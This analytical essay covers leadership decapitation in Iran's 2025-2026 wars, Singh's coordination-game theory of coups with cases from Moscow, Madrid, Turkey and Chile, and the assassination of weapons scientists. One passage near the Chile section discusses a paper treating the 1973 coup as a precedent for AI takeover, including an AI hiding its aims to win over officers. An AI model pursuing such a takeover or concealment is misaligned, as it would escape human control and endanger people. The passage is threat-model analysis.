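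By March 1, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain together reported intercepting 969 Iranian drones and 307 ballistic missiles. These are running totals, so they don't show whether the fire was falling, but they do show that Iranian units fired heavily after the top command was dead. Long-range drones need much less launching equipment than ballistic missiles. If missing orders had been the main thing holding back the missile crews, one would expect them to hold back the drone crews too. The comparison isn't conclusive, since different units with different instructions may have fired the two weapons.

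Losing its leaders probably hurt Iran's coordination more than its volume of fire. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Iran's small waves of missiles were badly coordinated if they were meant to overwhelm Israel's defenses. But Iran had also struggled to organize large barrages in June 2025, so the weakness was not entirely new. After an Iranian drone hit Oman, which had mediated between Iran and the United States, Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the attack was "not our choice." He said Iran's military units were "independent" and "somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance.

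Araghchi's account fits a mosaic defense, but he also had a diplomatic reason to blame isolated units for an attack on a friendly country. In April, opposition media reported that Pezeshkian had accused Vahidi and another general of escalating strikes on the Gulf states "unilaterally." If that report is true, senior commanders ordered at least some of the attacks, and the government couldn't control its generals.

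Iran was still firing at the end of the third week, when a missile injured at least 40 people in an Israeli town, Euronews reported. But the Institute for the Study of War cites a New York Times report from late March that the deaths of commanders had complicated Iran's efforts to organize retaliation. Properly separating the effects of lost leaders from those of lost launchers would require daily launch counts for each unit and the dates on which it lost its commander and its equipment.

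After two wars in which local units kept fighting without much direction, Iran moved to centralize its command, which suggests that its leaders also thought coordination was a problem. On August 10, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Mojtaba Khamenei ordered the military to finish merging its general staff, which sets strategy, with the headquarters that runs operations in wartime. His father had separated the two in 2016. The institute thinks the regime wanted quicker decisions and better cooperation between the Guards and the regular army.

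### Resilience, and Austin Long's doubt

Most analysts think Iran proved resilient. Williams writes that it quickly replaced its leaders and kept fighting, and The Washington Times found that its government had kept functioning despite occasional organizational chaos. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, accepts that Iran's economy, industry and some of its military capabilities are weaker, but he sees a "new, bolder, self-confident Iran." Its new leaders had survived months of bombing and learned how much pressure they could put on other countries by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

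Iran's leaders also had less reason to give in than Delcy Rodríguez did in Venezuela. In Iran, the attackers had announced that they wanted to topple the regime, and messages sent through hacked Iranian websites urged the security forces to lay down their arms. Mojtaba Khamenei had just lost his father and other relatives. A leader who made concessions could not be confident that the attackers would spare him.

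Austin Long, a senior fellow at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, is less certain that decapitation must fail against a state. He explained why in an interview with the French magazine *L'Express*, which the Bulgarian news site Fakti published in English. His research found decapitation ineffective against structured organizations, and he expected Iran's army and Guards to keep finding replacements because they are large and have existed for decades. But he pointed out that most research on decapitation concerns terrorists and insurgents, who mainly need to survive, while a state's leaders also have to keep order and collect taxes. Long argued that if an attacker keeps killing those leaders, the state will find it increasingly hard to function, and perhaps the fifth successor to the supreme leader will decide to negotiate.

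This is a good reason not to apply the results for militant groups directly to governments. However, states have far more of the bureaucracy that Jordan credits with protecting militant groups, and routine work such as tax collection can continue without new instructions every week. Long's argument is therefore strongest if the attacker also removes officials well below the top, or if new leaders are so afraid of being targeted next that they can't meet or communicate.

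Iran's experience doesn't really show whether an organization can withstand a sustained loss of leaders. The main campaign of killings lasted about a month before a ceasefire in April, and the country has had to replace its supreme leader only once. Vahidi, however, was the Guards' third commander in less than nine months, and the general staff also had its third chief in that time. Both organizations kept working, but Iran had eight months to recover between the two rounds of killings. Losing leaders every few weeks for a year would be a much harder test.

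Iran's government is struggling. Consumer prices rose 85.8 percent in the year to November 21, and the currency fell to a record low of three million rials to the dollar, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. GZERO Media's *How is Iran’s regime still in power?* reports that Tehran has hours-long power cuts every week and that the government has discussed rationing bread. But an American naval blockade, new sanctions and the bombing of industry would have caused severe economic trouble even if every minister had survived. Large protests over the economy had broken out before the war, in December 2025 and January 2026.

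The clearest sign that the loss of leaders has made governing harder is that a general has moved into work normally done by the president's ministers. According to Critical Threats Project's *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026), Mohsen Rezaei, the general who now runs the Supreme National Security Council, has appointed deputies for the economy, infrastructure, food security, energy and social affairs. The project thinks he may be taking advantage of President Pezeshkian's lack of authority. The government may become less competent as a result, or quicker to act because fewer people share the decisions. Meanwhile, GZERO Media notes that the regime still exports about 200,000 barrels of oil a day and is recruiting more volunteers to suppress protests.

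A poorly governed country can also keep fighting for a long time. Long's argument is mainly about the state's ability to run the country, which an attacker may want to destroy for its own sake. An attacker that wants to end the war has to hope the country's leaders care enough about collecting taxes and supplying electricity to give up their other aims. Iran's leaders have so far cared more about the strait and staying in power.

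Iran is only one case, but it is good evidence that a large state can lose its ruler and nearly 50 senior officials without being paralyzed. It is much weaker evidence about a state that has no warning or loses everyone with the authority to appoint new leaders. Iran's survival is more impressive because the attackers had months to plan, had penetrated its communications and security forces, and claimed control of the air over Tehran by the second day. But Iran had learned from its losses in the 2025 war, and without that experience the government might not have had agreed replacements. The attackers also left alive the president, the speaker of parliament, the head of the judiciary and enough clerics to appoint a new supreme leader.

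### Proposals for more killings

The war was still going on in early December 2026. After the April ceasefire, talks in Islamabad failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports in response to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the fighting, but on July 8 the United States resumed heavy air strikes, accusing Iran of breaking the agreement on the strait. The United States later turned mainly to economic pressure, according to *Washington administration debates targeting Iran’s leaders*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

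By December neither side appeared close to winning. Trump said on December 1 that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran had attacked more ships and disabled some, and that American aircraft were hitting missile sites along the strait.

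In late November, NBC News reported that American officials were again discussing whether to kill senior Iranian leaders. Supporters argued that this could end the war by showing Iran's leaders that the United States could kill them whenever it wanted, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump administration mulls targeted killings of Iranian leaders to end war*. Opponents feared that the survivors would harden their positions, that Iran would retaliate against American officials and that future negotiations would suffer. Several members of the US cabinet had moved to military bases because of Iranian threats, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war*.

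Trump had made no decision and had indicated he might wait until after the new year. The evidence so far favors the opponents. Iran's leaders have known since February that the United States and Israel can kill them. This has made them more careful about where they go, but it hasn't made them accept American terms. Another round of strikes might still produce a successor who wants to negotiate, as Long suggested, but that successor would need the kind of authority and assurances that Rodríguez had.

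## Why does seizing the leader often fail to win a coup?

The attackers in Iran needed months of planning and a large air force to reach the country's leaders. Officers who plan a coup often have much easier access, because their own soldiers guard the palace or the parliament. Even so, plotters have captured a president or a whole cabinet and lost within days. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers take no part in starting a coup, and that the outcome depends on what each of them expects the others to do.

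### Two garrison commanders

Singh drew on hundreds of hours of interviews about coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The historian Danny Orbach reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and feared starting a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes officers who backed the side that was starting to win even though they preferred the other. He adds that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of an unresolved coup, still troubles military officers.

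Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Suppose two commanders, A and B, have garrisons near the capital. A slightly prefers the plotters, and B slightly prefers the government. The payoffs in this table are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B supports the coup | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports the coup** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
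| **A resists** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If one commander supports the coup and the other resists, their troops fight each other and both commanders get nothing. If both support it, B would rather have kept the government, but resisting alone would cut his payoff from 2 to 0. If both resist, A would likewise get nothing by supporting the coup alone. Joint support and joint resistance are both stable, and the commanders' preferences alone don't determine which one occurs.

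The result depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability B assigns to A supporting the coup. B expects a payoff of 2*p* from supporting it and 3(1 − *p*) from resisting, so he supports it if *p* is above 0.6. By the same reasoning, A supports it if he thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to. A rumor that raises B's estimate from 55 to 65 percent will switch him from resisting the coup to supporting it, even though the plotters have gained no soldiers.

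Capturing the leader can affect what the commanders expect. It can also change the payoffs, because B has less to defend if the president is dead. If B's payoff from joint resistance falls from 3 to 1, he will support the coup whenever *p* is above one third. But he will still resist if he is confident that A will.

One older view, held by the military strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup mainly as a battle, which the side with better secrecy, speed and tactics should win. His first rule is to seize the head of government before doing anything else, or at least kill him (Luttwak 2016, *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*). Another older view compares a coup to an election among officers, as one historian did when he told Orbach about the July 1944 plot against Hitler.

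Singh objects to both views. Soldiers on the losing side of a coup usually surrender or flee, which would be odd if they were fighting a battle to the end. If officers were voting for the side they liked, unpopular plotters would rarely win. "Most of the military is sitting in the middle," Singh said in *Why Turkey’s coup failed, according to an expert* (2016).

### Rank, radio stations and the parliament building

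Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which (238) succeeded. Anderson (2016) explains in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that an attempt counts only if some part of the military, police or security forces openly acts to overthrow the government. It counts as successful if the plotters displace the government for at least a week and install a substantively different one.

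Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defense ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for other officers.

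Singh argues that this is because generals can more easily convince their colleagues that the coup has already won, since they know the other commanders personally and control what many of them hear. But in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that higher rank may also bring more military power, so the figures fit the battle view as well.

The timing of coups also makes the figures hard to interpret. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the danger of execution, so the overall success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. Some of the gap between ranks could arise because a captain who expects to be arrested next week may try at poor odds, while a general may be able to wait for better ones.

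Singh advises plotters to broadcast that they have already won and that most of the military supports them, and not to spend much time on the justice of their cause. The announcement must also be public, because an officer needs to know that other officers have heard it. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he discusses the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who used Twitter to urge the army to abandon Nicolás Maduro. A commander who saw the message didn't know how many others had seen it. Guaidó also appeared with low-ranking soldiers instead of a general, and Maduro stayed in power.

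Plotters also seize places with little military value. Singh says in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the parliament building has no tactical relevance, but that taking it is like replacing one side's flag with the other's. Airports and bridges have some practical use, and holding them also makes the plotters look in charge.

### Moscow, August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials sent a delegation to President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea. He refused to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, so they kept him there with his telephone lines cut. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that his vice president, Gennady Yanaev, had taken over. The group included the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and it sent tanks into Moscow.

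The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, who had won election as president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, two months earlier. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called the takeover illegal. The building's telephones still worked, and that evening state television, which the plotters were supposed to control, showed some of his appearance. Viewers also saw Yanaev's hands trembling at a press conference.

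Yeltsin supplied the rival signal. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, part of it was misinformation, spread by Yeltsin's side, that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters had far more force, but they became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed on August 21, and Gorbachev was back in Moscow the next morning.

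The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, finds this case compelling because the coup failed even though all the top officers supported it. That slightly overstates their unity, since the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. Commanders also had a moral reason to hesitate, with tens of thousands of civilians around the parliament. Still, the side with most of the tanks lost, which is hard to explain if a coup is mainly a battle.

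Isolating Gorbachev kept him from organizing resistance but did not stop others. His refusal to cooperate had already hurt the plotters, who wanted him to authorize the state of emergency and instead had to claim he was ill.

### Madrid, February 1981

The Spanish plotters captured many more leaders. On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, a militarized police force, burst into the lower house of parliament during a vote on a new prime minister. They took hostage the outgoing prime minister, nearly all his ministers and about 350 members of parliament. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets, and in Madrid soldiers occupied the state broadcaster for a time.

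King Juan Carlos was still free. He was commander in chief, and the plotters had been telling other officers that he supported them, so he was the person who could most convincingly contradict them. He spent the evening telephoning regional commanders, while deputy ministers who had not been in the chamber formed a temporary government. Shortly after 1 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform and rejected the coup. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

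Juan Carlos's telephone calls had already helped persuade most commanders not to join the coup before this broadcast, so Singh probably gives the broadcast too much credit when he says in On the Media that the king defeated the coup with it. Unlike the private calls, though, the broadcast let every commander know that the others had heard the same order. The king could make it only because the soldiers had left the broadcaster hours earlier.

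Orbach describes a similar case in Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the city center. Some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Orbach objects that Singh's theory leaves too little room for ideology, since the emperor's word was final only because officers considered him divine. The objection is fair, but it largely fits the theory, because ideology can determine whose announcement everyone expects others to obey.

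### Turkey, July 2016

The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt failed to catch President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) date the start of the coup to about 10 p.m. on July 15. Soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul, took the chief of the general staff hostage and made a newsreader on state television read their statement. Erdoğan was at a seaside resort and left his hotel before the soldiers sent to capture him arrived.

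Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım sent the first rival signal about an hour after the coup began, when he telephoned a television station and said that a faction of the military was attempting an illegal takeover. Soon after midnight Erdoğan made a video call to CNN Türk, a private channel that the plotters had not yet shut down. The presenter held her phone up to the camera while he told his supporters to go into the streets. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and the main opposition parties and the general commanding the army in Istanbul condemned the coup. Many of the soldiers involved had surrendered by morning. Yıldırım put the number of dead at 265.

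Television did more than the smartphone to defeat the 2016 coup attempt against Erdoğan, although people often credit the phone. Erdoğan apparently couldn't reach a studio, so he used a phone to get on the air. *Facetiming the Coup* (Healy 2016) compares his call to Juan Carlos's broadcast.

Rabinowitz and Orbach think the Turkish case counts against Singh's theory, because the plotters seized a national broadcaster and lost anyway. Singh replies that they used it badly, by having a newscaster read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face will probably go to prison or die if the coup fails, so viewers will assume he expects to win. This is plausible, but the theory is hard to disprove if any failure can be blamed on a poor message. A proper test would require judging the message before anyone knew how the coup ended.

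Turkey also casts doubt on Singh's view that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a theoretical model in which protest is a public signal that helps elites coordinate against a leader. By the same reasoning, a crowd defending a government could help officers coordinate against a coup. But leaders need to be able to gather such a crowd quickly. Esen and Gumuscu say the ruling party's money and its hold over conventional and social media helped it mobilize.

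Some writers dispute that it was a coup. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argued that scholars had accepted the government's account too readily. A more convincing reply in the same journal pointed out that a staged coup would have needed scores of soldiers willing to face death or life imprisonment, and concluded that a genuine but badly executed attempt was the simpler explanation.

Luttwak considers the failure to seize Erdoğan the plotters' basic mistake. They would certainly have done better if they had caught him, since his call brought out large crowds. But Yıldırım, the opposition parties and the general in Istanbul had also spoken against the coup. The coup attempts in Moscow and Madrid show that other people can replace a captured leader if they have enough authority and can reach the public.

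### Chile, September 1973

Chile is the clearest counterexample. On June 29, 1973, a single tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago. The army's commander, Carlos Prats, led loyal troops against the regiment and ended the revolt within hours. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of many of his generals.

On September 11, the army under its new commander, Augusto Pinochet, acted together with the navy, the air force and the national police. The navy and the police had new chiefs that day because the plotters had pushed aside the commanders who would not join. The four services demanded President Salvador Allende's resignation in a radio statement that named their chiefs. Aircraft bombed the transmitters of pro-government stations.

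Allende could still speak to the country. In a final address on one of the last friendly radio stations, he refused to resign but told his supporters not to sacrifice themselves. No commander with a substantial force came to his aid. Around noon the air force bombed the palace, and he shot himself as soldiers entered it. Some of his supporters fought on in factories and working-class neighborhoods, but the army crushed most of this resistance within days.

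Allende's death ended resistance at the center because almost everyone who commanded troops already considered the outcome settled. His supporters also had no obvious successor to rally around. Eduardo Frei, the president of the Senate and a former president of Chile, had opposed Allende and at first defended the coup. By contrast, plotters held Gorbachev and the Spanish cabinet captive while many officers were still deciding what to do. Holding the leader helps plotters only if undecided officers take it as proof that the coup has won.

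The Chilean case also shows that plotters can make success look certain without a history of successful coups. Anderson warns against applying the same theory to both countries where coups are routine and Chile, where the coup was an utter break with legitimacy. Singh found that past successes make people expect the next coup to succeed. Chile's commanders had no recent successful coup behind them, so they reached agreement among themselves beforehand.

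Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the coup against Allende in Chile as a historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Chin notes that Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 percent only six months earlier, yet he could do little to stop the military from turning against him. In Chin's comparison, a powerful group with different aims prepares in secret, takes control quickly and is very hard to remove, as in Chile, where the dictatorship lasted 17 years. Chin accepts that people carried out the whole coup but suggests that an autonomous AI could one day organize something similar remotely.

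The comparison is a reasonable warning about speed and secrecy but a weaker model of how an AI would get people to obey. Soldiers were used to obeying Pinochet and his fellow senior officers, and most followed orders on September 11, 1973. An AI without that authority would first have to acquire it or act through people who had it. People using AI to carry out their own coup would be closer to the Chilean example.

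An AI might also do without human soldiers. In Chin's main takeover scenario, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. That would not be the kind of coordination game Singh describes, because the AI wouldn't need undecided officers to join it. The officers would also have nothing to gain by joining, whereas a Chilean officer who went along with the coup could usually keep his life and career. In Capozza's model, fear of a purge helps plotters only up to a point, because nobody wants to join a group that seems likely to destroy its own supporters. An AI that hid its aims might still win officers over.

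## Does killing or removing scientists stop a programme?

Several states have tried to stop weapons programs by killing key people, or are widely suspected of trying. Some of those programs kept going, and the ones that ended usually had other serious problems too. Killing key people might seem more effective against a weapons program than against a government, because a new chief engineer doesn't automatically gain the old one's skill the way a new president gains the old one's authority.

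### What a program loses with a scientist

Some of a scientist's knowledge is on paper or in computer files and survives him as long as the copies do. Another part is tacit knowledge, skill that he learned by practice and can't fully put into words. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions. A senior scientist may also lead a team, deciding what it works on, finding money for it and keeping its members together.

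Leadership can matter even if the leader is not the best scientist. Walter Dornberger, an artillery officer, ran the German army's rocket programme from the early 1930s. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, credits him with keeping his superiors' confidence through years of setbacks, which a pure technician probably could not have done.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is easier to lose than written knowledge. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

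Physicists badly underestimated the work needed to build the first atomic bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

Copying the bomb was also slow. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skills explain only part of the delay. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a noticeably different design,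 even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

The researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The American designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that the programs could not replace human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in the mid-1990s, and the number was falling as people retired.

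MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is about a long gap in which nobody passes the skill on. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the example of a two-generation break. An attacker who kills only some of the designers leaves colleagues who can train others. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a country starting again would know from earlier programs how hard the task is, could draw on people with useful skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and might need less expertise to build a crude bomb. Their evidence suggests that losing its experts could set a capable state back several years, but only if it lost nearly all of them.

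### The raid on Peenemünde

On the night of August 17, 1943, Britain sent 597 bombers to attack Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where Dornberger's team was developing the V-2 rocket. Forty aircraft did not return. The official history puts the death toll at 735.

The raid largely failed in one of its main aims, which was to kill scientists and technicians. Defense Media Network reports that only two important people died. *Operation Hydra* identifies them as Walter Thiel, a specialist in rocket engines, and a chief engineer named Walther. Most of the dead were foreign laborers, whose camp the first bombers hit by mistake. In an account reproduced by The National Archives, Group Captain John Searby, who directed the raid from the air, later wrote that 250 scientific workers had died. He included workers "of varying degrees of importance," which may explain part of the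 difference.

Estimates of the delay differ just as widely. Searby put it at six months, and Defense Media Network put it at about six weeks. The longer figure probably includes delays with other causes. After the raid, the Germans gave up a plan to assemble rockets at Peenemünde and two other factories. They moved the work to an underground factory in the Harz mountains, where production began in January 1944. The official history considers the original plan poor anyway. Hitler also ordered the team to move most test launches east, beyond the reach of Allied bombers.

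At the new site, so many rockets broke up before reaching their targets that the Germans soon had to suspend production. The engineers at first suspected heat and packed glass wool around the fuel tanks. They eventually traced the problem to a weakness in the hull and reinforced it with steel. The first V-2 did not hit London until September 8, 1944. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Neufeld attributes most of the program's delays to the difficulty of the technology.

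Thiel's death also came too late to do much damage. A V-2 had made its first fully successful flight on October 3, 1942, with an engine he had helped to develop, so by August 1943 his colleagues had drawings, test results and working engines. If he had died in 1937, when the V-2 was little more than a plan, the loss might have delayed the program far more. Dornberger and Wernher von Braun, the program's technical head, survived the raid.

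### Egypt's German engineers

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired four rockets, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser boasted that they could reach any target south of Beirut. German engineers, some of them veterans of the Nazi rocket program, were doing the hardest work. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, tried to frighten the engineers into leaving.

In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who ran a company in Munich that bought parts for Egypt's rocket programme, disappeared. In November one parcel bomb badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, a leading engineer, and another killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In February 1963 a gunman in West Germany shot at Hans Kleinwächter, who was working on the rockets' guidance, but missed. The next month Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened the daughter of another engineer. The scandal contributed to the resignation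 of the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel.

Most of the German engineers had left Egypt by the mid-1960s, and the country never developed a reliable guidance system for its rockets. Fear probably persuaded some of them to go. But West Germany, under pressure from Israel, had also arranged attractive jobs for them at home, and Egypt was short of money and fighting a war in Yemen. Egypt later bought Scud missiles from the Soviet Union and fired a few at the end of the 1973 war with Israel. Nobody can say how long the Mossad delayed Egypt's own rockets, because the engineers might never have solved the guidance problem.

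Egypt was unusually vulnerable because the people with the rarest skills were foreigners working for pay. They could go home, and they had no strong reason to risk their lives for Egypt.

### The killing of Gerald Bull

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, had spent much of his career on very large guns. In 1990 he was building one for Iraq with a barrel about 150 meters long, which he hoped would launch satellites. On March 22 a gunman killed him outside his apartment in Brussels. Many writers suspect the Mossad, but nobody has proved who ordered the killing.

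Few weapons projects have depended as much on one man as this one did on Bull, who supplied the design, the experience and the leadership. His company broke up soon after his death, and Iraq never finished the full-size gun.

But his death was only one of the project's problems. Less than three weeks later, British customs officers seized eight sections of the barrel bound for Iraq. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August and came under an international embargo, and after the Gulf War the United Nations had the remaining parts destroyed. The project might well have failed even if Bull had lived, so there is no meaningful estimate of how long his death delayed it. Armies in several countries kept using the long-range howitzers he had designed earlier, because manufacturers already knew how to make them.

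### Iran's nuclear scientists

Iran has lost far more scientists to assassination than any other country in these cases. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Iran blamed Israel for all four deaths. Fereydoon Abbasi, a nuclear physicist, survived an attack the day Shahriari died and became head of Iran's atomic energy organization less than three months later.

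In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush east of Tehran. He had directed Iran's secret nuclear weapons project until the government halted it in 2003, and Israeli officials said he had kept its experts together afterward. Iran therefore mainly lost a leader. Within a week, its parliament passed a law requiring more uranium enrichment and limiting inspections.

Iran's uranium enrichment advanced a long way during the years of the killings. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in 2010 and to 60 percent in 2021, not far short of the roughly 90 percent normally used in weapons. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of the 60 percent material, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. This makes it hard to argue that the killings stopped the program. But enrichment is an industrial process that employs many trained people, whereas designing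 a bomb depends on far fewer, so the killings could have slowed weapons design without affecting the uranium figures.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman that the scientists' deaths had a great impact on Iran's nuclear program. He may be right, but other things were slowing the program over the same period. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges around 2010. Explosions hit the main enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. Sanctions made parts harder to buy, and an international agreement limited enrichment from early 2016 until Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019.

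During the war of June 2025, Israel killed many Iranian nuclear scientists within days, including Abbasi, and some died in the first hours. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press (AP) that at least 14 had been killed and that losing the group had set the program back by quite a number of years. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US State Department official who specializes in nuclear proliferation, also expected a delay, but told the AP that the blueprints would survive and the next generation of PhD students would be able to work things out.

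Zarka and Fitzpatrick disagree partly about tacit knowledge. Zarka was counting on the loss of people who had worked together for years, while Fitzpatrick thought written records and new recruits would eventually make up for it. The view of Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was closer to Fitzpatrick's. He said that Iran could resume some enrichment within months and that nobody could undo what it had learned.

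The Pentagon estimated that the 2025 war had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment of the bombing suggested only a few months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the scientists' deaths, because American and Israeli aircraft also bombed the main enrichment sites, and a weapon designer has little to work with if nobody can enrich uranium or turn it into metal.

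The 2026 war made the effect of killing scientists harder to isolate. Israel said that its first strikes on February 28 killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, who headed the defense research organization that Fakhrizadeh had founded, and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, a former head of the organization. They died in the same attack as Iran's supreme leader and several top commanders, and more bombing of nuclear sites followed. Measuring their importance would require knowing how fast weapons design was progressing before and after they died, but Iran denies that it was designing weapons.

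### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

The effect of losing scientists is easier to isolate in historical data on ordinary science. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) studied two kinds of loss at universities under Nazi rule. From 1933 the government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed some departments' buildings and left others standing.

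The government did not choose its victims by how well their departments were doing, and the bombers did not aim at buildings according to the quality of the research inside. The losses were very uneven, with some departments losing nobody and mathematics at Göttingen losing more than half its staff. Waldinger could therefore compare how the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments changed after losses of different sizes.

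When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. (One standard deviation is a typical difference between departments.) Losing leading scientists was especially damaging. Losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

For a weapons program, the comparison probably overstates the importance of people relative to equipment, because a mathematician needs little equipment and a uranium program needs centrifuges. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) make a similar distinction in *The returns to physical capital*. A university can buy standard laboratory equipment again, but losing specialized equipment that scientists have built up for a particular purpose does lasting harm.

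Consistent with Waldinger's main result, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that the loss of scientists was the main reason Ukrainian research declined after Russia's full-scale invasion. They recommend that reconstruction focus on keeping researchers in science and encouraging others to return.

### When leading life scientists die

In their first study of the deaths of leading life scientists, MIT economist Azoulay and his colleagues followed the surviving co-authors of 112 who had died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), an MIT summary of an earlier version by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, adds that the loss did not affect current collaborations and that the decline took several years to appear. If weapons teams behave similarly,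 killing a leading scientist would do less to stop a project near completion than to weaken the next one.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared fields in which a star scientist had died with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 deaths, the increase averaged 8.6 percent. These additional articles were also more likely than usual to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the field.

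Some outsiders had evidently stayed away while the field's star scientist was alive. A star can dominate a field's ideas and money, and his allies can sometimes keep newcomers out even after his death. A weapons program may have a similar problem if its chief insists on a bad design. But the newcomers in Azoulay's data could read the published research and choose the field for themselves, while a secret program has to find recruits, check their loyalty and train them.

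### What decides whether a program survives

Zarka's count gives the number of dead but not the number of people who could do their work, which is the most important unknown in Iran's case. Losing 14 or more experienced weapons designers would be a disaster if the country had only twenty, but if it had trained a hundred, the survivors could probably continue and teach others.

A programme's maturity also matters, but it can vary from one part of the programme to another. By 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades but had never tested a nuclear weapon. MacKenzie describes tests as crucial to designers' judgment because they show designers and everyone else whether that judgment is good. Designers who have never seen a test have fewer proven skills to pass on, and their successors may have to find and correct the same mistakes.

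A programme can replace people faster if its students have already worked with the experts. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and a detailed description of the American bomb, but no one who had built one, and it took four years to build its own. A government that keeps even a few experienced designers alive should need less time to train replacements for the others, provided it still has the material and equipment.

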